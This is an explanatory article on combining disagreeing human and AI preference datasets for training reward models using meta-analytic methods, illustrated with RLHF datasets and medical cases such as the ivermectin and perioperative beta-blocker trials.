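# Combining preference datasets that disagree: meta-analytic methods for reward models

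## Preference datasets, reward models and meta-analysis

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how well people would like that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluently learns which of its possible answers people prefer. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person, or now often another AI model, picked one of two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons are expensive to collect, and groups outside the large companies mostly rely on public collections, often several at once. Different people made these collections under different instructions, and the choices in them don't always reflect the same standard for a good response.

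Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Trials of the same drug differ in their patients, doses and length of follow-up, and their results conflict. Researchers use meta-analysis, a family of statistical methods, to combine these results and measure how much they disagree. The same methods can be applied to preference datasets by treating each dataset as a study. The case for doing so rests mostly on analogy, because few published tests have applied these methods to reward models.

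### From a choice to a score

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs gathered under one procedure. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response was preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label does not record why, and the user may have cared about the correct name or simply liked the longer, more careful reply.

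To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's score. Equal scores give even odds. With a one-point lead, A is preferred 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%.

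Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. They remove its last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust all the parameters θ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the N pairs, where w marks the winning response and l the losing one:

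$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair that the model ranks in agreement with its label by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss. A pair that it ranks against the label by two points adds about 2.13 and pulls roughly seven times as strongly on the score difference. Mistaken labels therefore have an effect out of proportion to their number, because a good model will disagree with them and training will push hardest on those pairs.

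The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) still train with this loss in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, although they change how much each pair counts.

The scores then steer the language model. The usual aim is to raise the expected score of its responses while charging a penalty, of strength η, for moving away from the model that training started from. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write down the ideal solution to this problem:

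$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big)$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and π* the trained one. With η at 0.1, the value in their experiments, if one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training only approximates this, but the exponent is why small systematic errors in the scores can do so much damage.

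Dong and colleagues trained their language model in rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst response to each prompt became a new training pair. The language model's responses became much longer than the starting model's. The team suspected that the reward model favored longer responses, and thought the preference data was a likely source of this bias.

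### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators produced many of the best-known datasets, but they followed very different procedures. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India labelled conversations for the Community Alignment dataset. They earned 28 to 90 dollars an hour and were instructed to follow their own opinion, not an external rubric. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), annotators instead followed a written guideline for each item and had to use a search engine whenever a judgement depended on facts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues concede that this makes labels more consistent but reflects minority preferences somewhat less well. Both procedures yield "human preferences", and a reward model trained on the two together cannot distinguish them unless someone supplies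 that information.

Public chat-comparison sites collect votes without hiring annotators. On Arena, the largest, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Driss and colleagues use 155,577 of these votes and another 10,000 examples that Arena flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate the site.

Forum votes cost even less to collect. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes posts from 18 sections of Reddit, including boards for bakers and engineers, and pairs two comments on the same post. The comment with more votes counts as the preferred one. People wrote both comments, and voters did not have to compare them side by side. Dong and colleagues kept a pair only if one comment had more than twice the score of the other, and took at most five pairs per post.

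AI models now produce a large share of preference labels. In UltraFeedback, four language models answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Anyone can turn those ratings into preference pairs. Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel pairs that Arena's visitors had voted on, so the prompts and responses stayed the same and only the labeller changed. Such comparisons are rare because most datasets differ from each other in prompts, responses and labellers at once.

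The datasets differ in the preferences they record. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how features of a response shift its chance of winning, holding length constant. Refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 percentage points among Arena's voters, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points among the annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Slang raises the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, and a neutral, formal tone raises it by 9 points in PRISM. These are associations, and the Arena and HH-RLHF figures concern slightly different features, but the differences are hard to read as noise around one shared standard. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets "may encode contradictory signals", and they cite the recipe in *RLHF Workflow* as an example of such mixing.

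### What a real mixture contains

Many open reward models have been trained on that recipe, which was released under the name RLHFlow. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, used a version with eight datasets. The pair counts they report appear below, with the prompt counts and labellers that Dong and colleagues list for the same datasets.

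| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Share of pairs | Prompts | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 42.7% | 63,591 | 19.7% |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 20.3% | 76,086 | 23.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | Human annotators | 115,396 | 14.5% | 115,092 | 35.6% |
| SHP | Reddit votes | 93,301 | 11.7% | 31,003 | 9.6% |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 37,131 | 4.7% | 8,592 | 2.7% |
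| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | 26,874 | 3.4% | 6,975 | 2.2% |
| Distilabel-Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 1.9% | 14,740 | 4.6% |
| Distilabel-Orca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 0.9% | 6,791 | 2.1% |
| Total | | 796,391 | | 322,870 | |

Reported sizes of the RLHFlow mixture differ. The Skywork team calls the collection "Preference 700K" and counts eight sources. Dong and colleagues list two more datasets, one for code and one for mathematics, which bring the total to 848,965 pairs. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which version each team used.

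The simplest way to use the table is merging, which means putting all pairs together and training one reward model on them. If dataset k has nₖ pairs out of N, and Lₖ is the average loss on that dataset, the merged loss is

$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, L_k$$

Each dataset gets a weight equal to its share of the pairs, whatever its quality. Dong and colleagues trained on all ten of their datasets in batches of 512 pairs, so an average batch holds about 205 pairs from UltraFeedback and 4 from Distilabel-Orca. In the eight-dataset version, GPT-4 supplied the labels for almost two thirds of the pairs. Its labels therefore had twice the weight of all the human labels together, which seems to be a result of the dataset sizes rather than a deliberate choice.

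The counts depend a good deal on how pairs are formed. Four responses to one prompt make six possible pairs, so UltraFeedback's 63,591 prompts could yield up to 381,546 pairs, and 340,025 remain after pairs with tied scores are removed. HH-RLHF has almost exactly one pair per prompt, but it has the most prompts of any dataset in the mixture, while UltraFeedback ranks third. Filtering rules also affect the counts. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes an earlier mixture with 198,556 pairs from SHP, more than a quarter of the 749,702 total. RLHFlow has 93,301 pairs from SHP, under 12% of its total.

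These choices probably affect the finished reward model. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between reward and response length of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, the reward model trained on that earlier mixture, and 0.06 for their own. They attribute part of the improvement to UltraInteract, Capybara and Orca, in which the preferred responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones. The two reward models also started from different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

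Builders of mixtures do consider quality. Dong and colleagues deleted roughly a tenth of their data, including pairs whose two scores were too close to trust. The Skywork team filtered much more heavily, training its main models on 26 million pairs out of a pool of 40 million, from more than 40 sources. But a filter can only give a pair a weight of zero or one, so all the pairs it keeps count equally, and a dataset's total weight still depends on how many of its pairs are kept.

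### Meta-analysis

The statistician Gene Glass coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976 for the statistical analysis of results from many separate studies. Glass worked in education research, but he and Mary Lee Smith soon applied the idea to about 375 studies of psychotherapy. Reviewers had long argued about this research, each citing the studies they found convincing. In 1986 Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published a method for combining clinical trials that allows the trials' true effects to differ. It became the standard method in medicine for decades.

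A meta-analysis does not usually start from the raw data of every patient. Each study contributes an effect estimate, for example how much a drug lowers blood pressure, and a standard error, which says how far that estimate is likely to be off by chance. In the basic version the combined estimate is a weighted average in which each study's weight is one over its squared standard error:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_k w_k \hat\theta_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2}$$

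Suppose one study finds an effect of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, and another finds 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Their weights are 100 and 25, so the weighted average is 0.52. This is much closer to the more precise study's estimate than the simple average of 0.4 is.

For preference data, this formula weights datasets in roughly the same way as merging them does. Suppose the effect is the log-odds that the longer of two responses wins. In a dataset of n independent pairs where the longer response wins close to half the time, the standard error is about 2/√n, so the weight is proportional to n. UltraFeedback would get 49 times the weight of Distilabel-Orca because it has 49 times as many pairs. Any improvement over merging therefore has to come from the rest of the method. This includes standard errors that account for repeated use of the same prompts, checks on the quality of each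 source and, most importantly, an allowance for heterogeneity, meaning true differences between datasets that would remain even with more pairs.

### Treating a dataset as a study

A preference dataset corresponds to a study in a meta-analysis, its annotators to the participants, and its labelling procedure to the protocol. The labelling procedure includes the instructions, the pay, the choice of prompts and the models that wrote the responses. Most of this analogy is straightforward. Medical reviewers read a trial's protocol to learn what its result means, and the contrast between Community Alignment and Skywork suggests that users of preference data should read the labelling procedure for the same reason.

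The analogy between clinical trials and preference datasets is imperfect. A trial estimates a fact about a treatment, whereas a preference dataset records what some people prefer, and two groups can differ without either being mistaken. If two careful trials of a blood-pressure drug disagree, researchers look for a flaw or for a difference between the patients. When Arena's voters dislike refusals and HH-RLHF's annotators favour them, there may be no flaw to find, in which case it is an open question whether there is a single true preference for an average to estimate. The meaning of "preferred" can also differ between datasets. In UltraInteract, which pairs correct with incorrect steps in solving a problem, it means something close to "right".

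Another difficulty is that UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs but, in effect, one annotator, GPT-4. A medical statistician would not accept one doctor's opinion of 340,025 patients as evidence of what doctors in general think. Having so many pairs makes the standard error tiny, but that error reflects only how precisely we know GPT-4's labelling habits. It does not measure how differently another annotator would have chosen.

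Researchers who run trials also choose the treatment they test, and most assign it at random. Builders of preference datasets rarely assign the features of a response at random, and they may not know which features vary. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the two responses in a pair tend to differ in tone or in whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which wrote four deliberately diverse answers that differ mainly in content. If both responses in every pair share a trait, the dataset contains no information about whether people want that trait, however many pairs it has.

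Searches of the preprint literature found no random-effects meta-analysis of preference datasets built to train a reward model, though one may exist elsewhere, for instance in statistics or medical journals. Such an analysis would let each dataset have its own true effect and estimate how widely those effects vary. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content, and reports finding no earlier efforts to measure and compare them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) is perhaps the nearest thing to a synthesis. It covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One version of Llama-3.1-8B started with an overall benchmark score of 50.1. Training it on any one of five existing datasets gave scores between 50.2 and 54.0, while training it on a filtered mixture of about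 190,000 pairs gave 56.0. This is good evidence that selecting data improves performance, at least on those benchmarks, but the paper does not estimate how far the datasets' underlying preferences differ.

The regressions of Movva and colleagues are closer in form to the effect estimates a meta-analysis needs, because they produce one coefficient per feature and dataset. But the team's software discovered the features separately in each dataset. "Refuses the user's request" in Arena and "engages violent or illegal requests instead of refusing" in HH-RLHF are related but different variables, so an average of their coefficients would have no clear meaning.

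## Choosing a quantity that can be compared across datasets

The effect estimates in a meta-analysis have to measure the same thing. This is easy with trials of blood-pressure drugs, because nearly all report a change in millimetres of mercury. Preference datasets have no such common outcome. They seldom share prompts, and when they do, the responses usually come from different models, so two groups of annotators have rarely judged the same pair. The analyst therefore has to construct an effect that can be estimated for every dataset. Three options are practical: preference rates on pairs that every source labels, a coefficient for a defined attribute such as caution, and the scores that reward models trained separately on each dataset give to common test pairs.

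### Shared anchor pairs

The cleanest way to compare sources of labels is to have each one label the same set of response pairs, called anchor pairs. Because the prompts and responses are identical, any difference in preference rates beyond chance comes from the labellers and their instructions.

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, comes close to this design because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those marks with the preference labels. Their measure, "strength", is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response over the other. For verbosity, strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and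 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. It varied more between datasets, from 0.16 in Arena to 0.26 in PRISM and 0.34 in MultiPref's human labels. Differences in prompts and responses may explain much of that wider spread, but testing this would require the datasets to share pairs.

Anchor pairs require new labels, so the labellers have to be available. A developer can easily send 500 pairs to an AI model, but usually can't reassemble the people who labelled an older dataset such as HH-RLHF. The design therefore suits developers collecting their own data better than those downloading existing datasets. It also seems untested as a way of setting weights for a reward model.

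### A coefficient for a defined attribute

For existing datasets, an attribute coefficient is usually the realistic choice. The analyst defines a trait and marks each pair with z = 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. A logistic regression then estimates the effect separately in each dataset k, holding the difference in length ℓ constant:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_k z + \gamma_k \ell$$

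The coefficient βₖ is the effect estimate. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features amounts to a logistic regression on feature differences, so this regression is in effect a reward model with two features.

Movva and colleagues also compared the same twelve features across five datasets, using an AI judge to apply fixed descriptions of them to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment.

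The trait needs a careful definition, because counting cautious phrases is a poor substitute for judging caution. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), such phrases had almost no association (−0.01) with how safe participants thought a response was. A synthesis also needs the odds that the more hedged answer wins, which a ratio of phrase counts does not give. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that GPT-4V had rated, using only pairs of similar length, and counted 1.48 times as many hedging phrases in the preferred answers. This suggests a preference for hedging, but a few heavily hedged answers could inflate the ratio.

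How often a trait occurs can also distort the comparison. On the strength measure of Findeis and colleagues, refusing to answer gets the same score, −0.05, in Arena and PRISM, but the judge saw a difference in refusal in only 7% of Arena's pairs and 16% of PRISM's. Within those pairs, their figures imply that the refusing response won about 12% of the time in Arena and 34% in PRISM. In MultiPref it won 59% of the time. As log-odds, the effects are about −1.9, −0.7 and +0.4. Strength works for its intended purpose of ranking traits by how much they matter in a dataset as a whole, but log-odds are the better input for a meta-analysis.

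Even a well-defined trait can mean different things in different conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted the claims users make in three datasets and found mostly factual claims in HH-RLHF and relatively more claims about morals, relationships and the users themselves in Community Alignment. Agreeing with a user about when an event happened is different from agreeing with their view of a quarrel, so it is safer to estimate the effect within one kind of prompt, such as borderline requests, and to record the kind of prompt as a possible moderator.

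### Scores on common test pairs

An attribute coefficient covers only traits that someone has defined. To compare datasets without that limit, a developer can train one reward model per dataset, starting from the same language model with the same settings, and score the same test pairs with each model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* did roughly this with four datasets and the benchmark RewardBench. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety, at every training size the team tried.

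The weakness is that the scores describe reward models, which depend on more than their datasets because they also have to extrapolate to responses unlike any they were trained on. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used published reward models to rank thousands of language models by their answers to the same instruction-following questions. They then reweighted other benchmarks to reproduce each ranking. For the largest language models, the reweighted benchmarks correlated 0.71 with the ranking from one reward model and only 0.33 with that from another. Both reward models were meant to measure helpfulness, but they were evidently not interchangeable.

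The test pairs must also be new to every reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, warns that public collections of real chats often overlap with benchmark test sets. The overlap can be small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 42 of about 10,000 prompts share a run of seven words or word pieces with a RewardBench prompt, and many of those only use a similar template. Reliable standard errors would require training each reward model many times on resampled data, which takes a lot of compute. Scores on test pairs therefore seem more useful as a check on the attribute coefficients than as the main effect.

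### A worked effect and its standard error

Suppose a dataset contains 106 pairs in which a user makes a borderline request and one answer is clearly more cautious than the other. Annotators chose the cautious answer in 66 pairs and the other answer in 40. Leaving length aside, the effect estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \ln\frac{66}{40} = 0.50, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{66}+\frac{1}{40}} = 0.20$$

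Caution raises a response's Bradley-Terry score by an estimated 0.5 log-odds. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89, which corresponds to win rates between 53% and 71%.

This standard error assumes 106 independent choices. If about eleven people made roughly ten choices each, the assumption fails, because someone who likes caution in one pair will probably like it in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With m labels per annotator and a correlation ρ between two labels from the same annotator,

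$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 0.20 to about 0.34. The 106 labels carry as much information as 38 independent ones. The interval widens to between −0.16 and 1.16, which includes zero.

In the same formula, m equals n when a single annotator labels all n pairs, so for win rates near one half the standard error approaches 2√ρ as n grows. If ρ is 0.2, that limit is 0.89, and labelling a million pairs instead of ten thousand barely reduces the error. The limit applies to UltraFeedback when it is used to estimate what annotators in general prefer. ρ can't be estimated from one annotator's data, so its value has to come from datasets with many annotators.

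Pairs that share a prompt also form a cluster. UltraFeedback's six pairs per prompt come from four ratings, which contain at most three independent differences. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) deals with this by grouping its 22,561 evaluation pairs by prompt into 12,554 clusters. A common way to get a usable standard error is to resample whole annotators or whole prompts and refit the regression each time. Findeis and colleagues resampled individual votes instead, so their intervals are probably too narrow wherever the same people voted repeatedly. Resampling annotators requires annotator identifiers, which Community Alignment includes.

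### When one group labels more noisily

A better standard error does not solve a second problem, which affects the coefficient itself. Suppose two groups value caution equally, but one labels twice as noisily, perhaps because its members were in a hurry. The coefficient in a logistic regression is the true effect α divided by the amount of noise s:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{s_k}$$

With α at 1 in both groups, the careful group's coefficient is 1.0 and the noisy group's is 0.5, so the cautious answer wins 73% of the time in the first dataset and 62% in the second. With 1,000 independent pairs in each, a standard test would show a clear disagreement about caution that doesn't exist. Reporting win rates instead of coefficients doesn't help, because noise also pulls win rates toward 50%.

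We cannot tell from the preference labels which explanation is right. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise. The usual Bradley-Terry model avoids the question by assuming the same noise for every annotator, an assumption that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states explicitly. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversing more of the labels moved the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5, until datasets that had looked different became indistinguishable.

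Sociologists have known about this problem for decades. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) examined the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. But every coefficient was smaller for women, as would happen if there were more unexplained variation among them. A model with that extra variation and identical effects for both sexes fitted the data acceptably (p = 0.13).

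"Noise" here includes anything that influences a choice but isn't in the regression, so a noisy group isn't necessarily careless. MultiPref may be an example. On the five traits where its annotators differed most, the preferences in one set of expert labels are 0.76 to 0.81 times as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's for four traits and 0.59 times as strong for the fifth. A nearly constant ratio suggests a difference in noise more than a difference in taste. Findeis and colleagues suspect that experts follow more complex rules, in which case their extra noise would consist of considerations that the measured traits leave out.

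Not everyone accepts that differences in noise invalidate comparisons between groups. Kuha and Mills re-examine what they call a widely believed problem, and Allison himself says that comparing raw coefficients may be acceptable for description. Someone who only wants to know how often Arena's voters choose the cautious answer can ignore the issue. But a reward model's scores guide a language model, and their size matters, so it would be a mistake to treat a group with noisy choices as one with weak preferences.

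One remedy is to compare ratios of coefficients. If the careful group's coefficients for caution and length are 1.0 and 0.8, and the noisy group's are 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 in both and the apparent disagreement disappears. This works only if both groups value length equally. If they don't, their disagreement about length distorts the comparison of caution. The ratio is also unstable when the length coefficient is near zero. Comparing signs is safer because, as Allison points out, differences in noise cannot turn a positive effect into a negative one. Such differences therefore can't explain why refusals lose in Arena and win in MultiPref.

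A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the noise. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each crowdworker a reliability β between −1 and 1 that multiplies the difference in scores. Only the product of reliability and score difference affects the labels, so the team fixes the overall spread of the scores to make the estimates unique. The same parameter could describe a whole dataset if the datasets share pairs or the analyst assumes they share values. Shared values are a strong assumption. A β of −1 is interpreted as an adversarial worker, but a group that sincerely holds the opposite preference would produce the same labels.

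There is some evidence that such parameters help. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gave each expert who judged answers to mental-health questions an individual offset and slope. The resulting model always ranked the answer that the question's writer preferred among the top three of five, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model did not do. This was tested on a small expert dataset, not on a reward model trained on several sources. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the need for assumptions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate what people value from how much attention they paid. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reaches a similar result for a model in which noise varies between responses, and shows that two additional probabilities for each individual response are enough to recover both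 score and noise.

Repeated labels offer more direct evidence. If every pair had a true gap of one point, members of the careful group would repeat their choice 61% of the time, and members of the noisy group 53%. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, seven annotators agreed with each other on an average of 66.9% of 750 pairs. One annotator who labelled all the pairs twice made the same choice both times on 89.7%. Careless labelling therefore seems to explain only a minor part of the disagreement, though this rests on one person, who may have remembered some answers. Repeated labels can't be used to distinguish carelessness from indifference, because people with no real preference also change their answers. Lower consistency on all kinds of pairs would suggest noise, while lower consistency only on pairs where caution is at stake would suggest weaker feelings about caution.

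Medical reviewers face a similar problem when trials measure depression on different questionnaires. They often divide each trial's effect by the standard deviation of its patients' scores, which gives the standardized mean difference. A three-point improvement then counts as 0.5 in a trial whose patients have a standard deviation of 6, but as 0.3 in a trial with more varied patients and a standard deviation of 10, even though the drug worked equally well in both. If all the trials use the same questionnaire, reviewers can avoid this by comparing the original points. Researchers can't do the same with preference data, because logistic coefficients are, in Allison's words, "inherently standardized".

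### Datasets that overlap

The approach so far treats the datasets as separate studies, but many are not, since they can share prompts, responses, labels or a labeller. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, UltraFeedback and a repackaged version, UltraFeedback-Binarized, are two of the four datasets in the original evaluation set and supply 89% of its pairs. Weighting the four datasets equally would give UltraFeedback half the total weight. The team therefore also ran analyses that treat the two versions as one family, which reduces UltraFeedback's share to a third.

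If two estimates have the same standard error s and a correlation r, their average has the standard error

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The average of two independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.20, has a standard error of 0.14. If the estimates come from two copies of one dataset, the correlation r between their errors is 1, and the standard error of the average is still 0.20. Because copies give identical estimates, including them also makes heterogeneity look smaller than it is.

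Medical reviewers can make the same error when one trial appears in several publications. Martin Tramèr and colleagues showed in 1997 that counting duplicated patient data inflated the apparent benefit of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, by 23%.

Shared prompts are a milder form of overlap. *PersonalLLM* (2024) took 78% of its 10,402 prompts from HH-RLHF and another 12% from HelpSteer, which makes the datasets similar in topic but doesn't duplicate any judgements if the responses and labels are new. Exact repeats are easy to remove. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) combined eight public datasets, kept only single-turn conversations and removed duplicates by matching prompt text, which left 112,400 pairs. But text matching can't detect a shared labeller. GPT-4 labelled four of the eight datasets in the RLHFlow mixture, so the four together provide little more evidence about how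 people choose than one would alone. A cautious analyst would combine them into a single estimate before including it in the meta-analysis.

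## Checking the datasets before combining them

The calculations so far assume that each dataset contains genuine labels, collected more or less as its builders describe. Medical reviewers have found that this kind of assumption can fail badly. If source j has an unknown bias bⱼ, a weighted average passes on part of it:

$$\text{error from source } j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, b_j$$

A dataset's weight depends on its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, whether or not the labels are real. Suppose the estimated effect of caution is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, in each of three sound datasets. In a fourth, where a script produced most of the labels, the estimate is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. The weighted average is −0.07. Equal weights raise it to 0.25, half the true value. Methods that give less weight to outliers would help here, because three sources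 agree and one doesn't, but not when most of the sources share a fault. The analyst has to find bad sources by examining them, and medicine has several well-documented cases of what happens when analysts don't.

### The ivermectin trials

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool combined the early randomised trials and at first found a risk ratio for death of 0.17, an 83% reduction. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that later published the analysis, describes how convincing this looked in NEJM Journal Watch's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). Hill had contacted the researchers who ran the largest trial, and they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. With more trials included, the reduction shrank to 56%, still highly significant, and the journal published that figure in July 2021.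 The analysis covered 24 trials and 3,328 patients, according to Chemistry World.

About a week later, a preprint server withdrew one of the trials, an Egyptian study by Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues, after a medical student and others raised concerns. Around 79 of its participants appeared to be duplicates, and some deaths were dated before the trial began. In August, Hill's team said they would retract their paper and submit a new version without the Egyptian study, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021).

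*Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) then sorted the trials by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.35) in the potentially fraudulent trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. The published abstract of the team's first paper, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021), now gives a risk ratio of 0.90, which is not statistically significant, from a main analysis that leaves out trials at high risk of bias.

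A smaller analysis in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of each exclusion more clearly. It combined three trials that counted confirmed infections. In Elgazzar's trial, 2% of the ivermectin group and 10% of the control group became infected. In an Argentine trial at high risk of bias, the rates were 3.4% and 21.4%. In the third trial, from Singapore, they were 14.6% on ivermectin and 13.7% on vitamin C. The combined effect was not significant even with all three trials (p = 0.17). The p-value rose to 0.39 without Elgazzar's trial and to 0.67 with only the Singapore trial left.

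A statistical test for disagreement probably would not have caught the problem, because several bad studies can look consistent if they err in the same direction. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* combined ten trials with 3,472 patients and found that ivermectin roughly halved the odds of death. I², the share of the variation between estimates attributed to true differences, was 29%, which the paper describes as low. But the log-odds effect was −1.06 in the trials at high risk of bias and −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, in those at low risk.

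Adding more studies doesn't help if they have the same faults. The statistics blog post *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022) discusses an analysis of 29 ivermectin studies, many of them very poor, that produced a risk ratio of 0.33 with a narrow interval. It advises throwing out studies with "huge unknown biases" first. Later evidence supports that advice. In *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a newer meta-analysis in which most trials had a low risk of bias, the risk ratio for death among hospital patients was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20).

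### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks and deaths. Much of the support came from DECREASE, a series of Dutch trials led by Don Poldermans. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, the team stopped the first trial early because the survival benefit seemed overwhelming, and American health bodies then made the treatment a measure of hospital quality. European guidelines recommended it too.

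Investigators at Poldermans's medical centre later found serious flaws in every DECREASE study they examined for which data survived. They judged one study's data to be fictitious. In another, the committee that supposedly reviewed patients' outcomes did not exist. The investigation did not cover the first trial, published in 1999, because it was too old, so nobody has established whether that trial was sound.

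The nine secure trials outside DECREASE had 10,529 patients. Of the 5,264 who received beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of the 5,265 who received a placebo. The combined risk ratio was 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60), a 27% increase in deaths. One large trial, POISE, dominates this result. The drugs did prevent some non-fatal heart attacks, which may have distracted attention from the deaths.

In the two DECREASE trials that compared deaths, the risk ratio was 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23). Inverse-variance weighting gives these trials less than 5% of the total weight, but adding them to the other nine changes the result from a significant increase in deaths to an inconclusive one, with a risk ratio of 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51). European guideline writers, who had included DECREASE, had concluded that the effect on deaths was neutral. A random-effects average would not have solved this problem, because it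 gives small studies more weight when studies disagree.

Wijeysundera, Duncan and colleagues (2014) found the same contrast in *Perioperative Beta Blockade in Noncardiac Surgery*, a review of the evidence for new American guidelines. The risk ratio for death was 0.42 in the DECREASE trials and 1.30 in the other trials, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Timing could have explained this without misconduct. All the other randomised trials started the drug within a day of surgery, while the DECREASE trials started earlier, and a gradual start might have been safer. The risk ratios alone could not show whether this explanation was correct. Doubts about DECREASE came from missing and invented records, and Wijeysundera and colleagues concluded that without those trials there was too little evidence about an early start.

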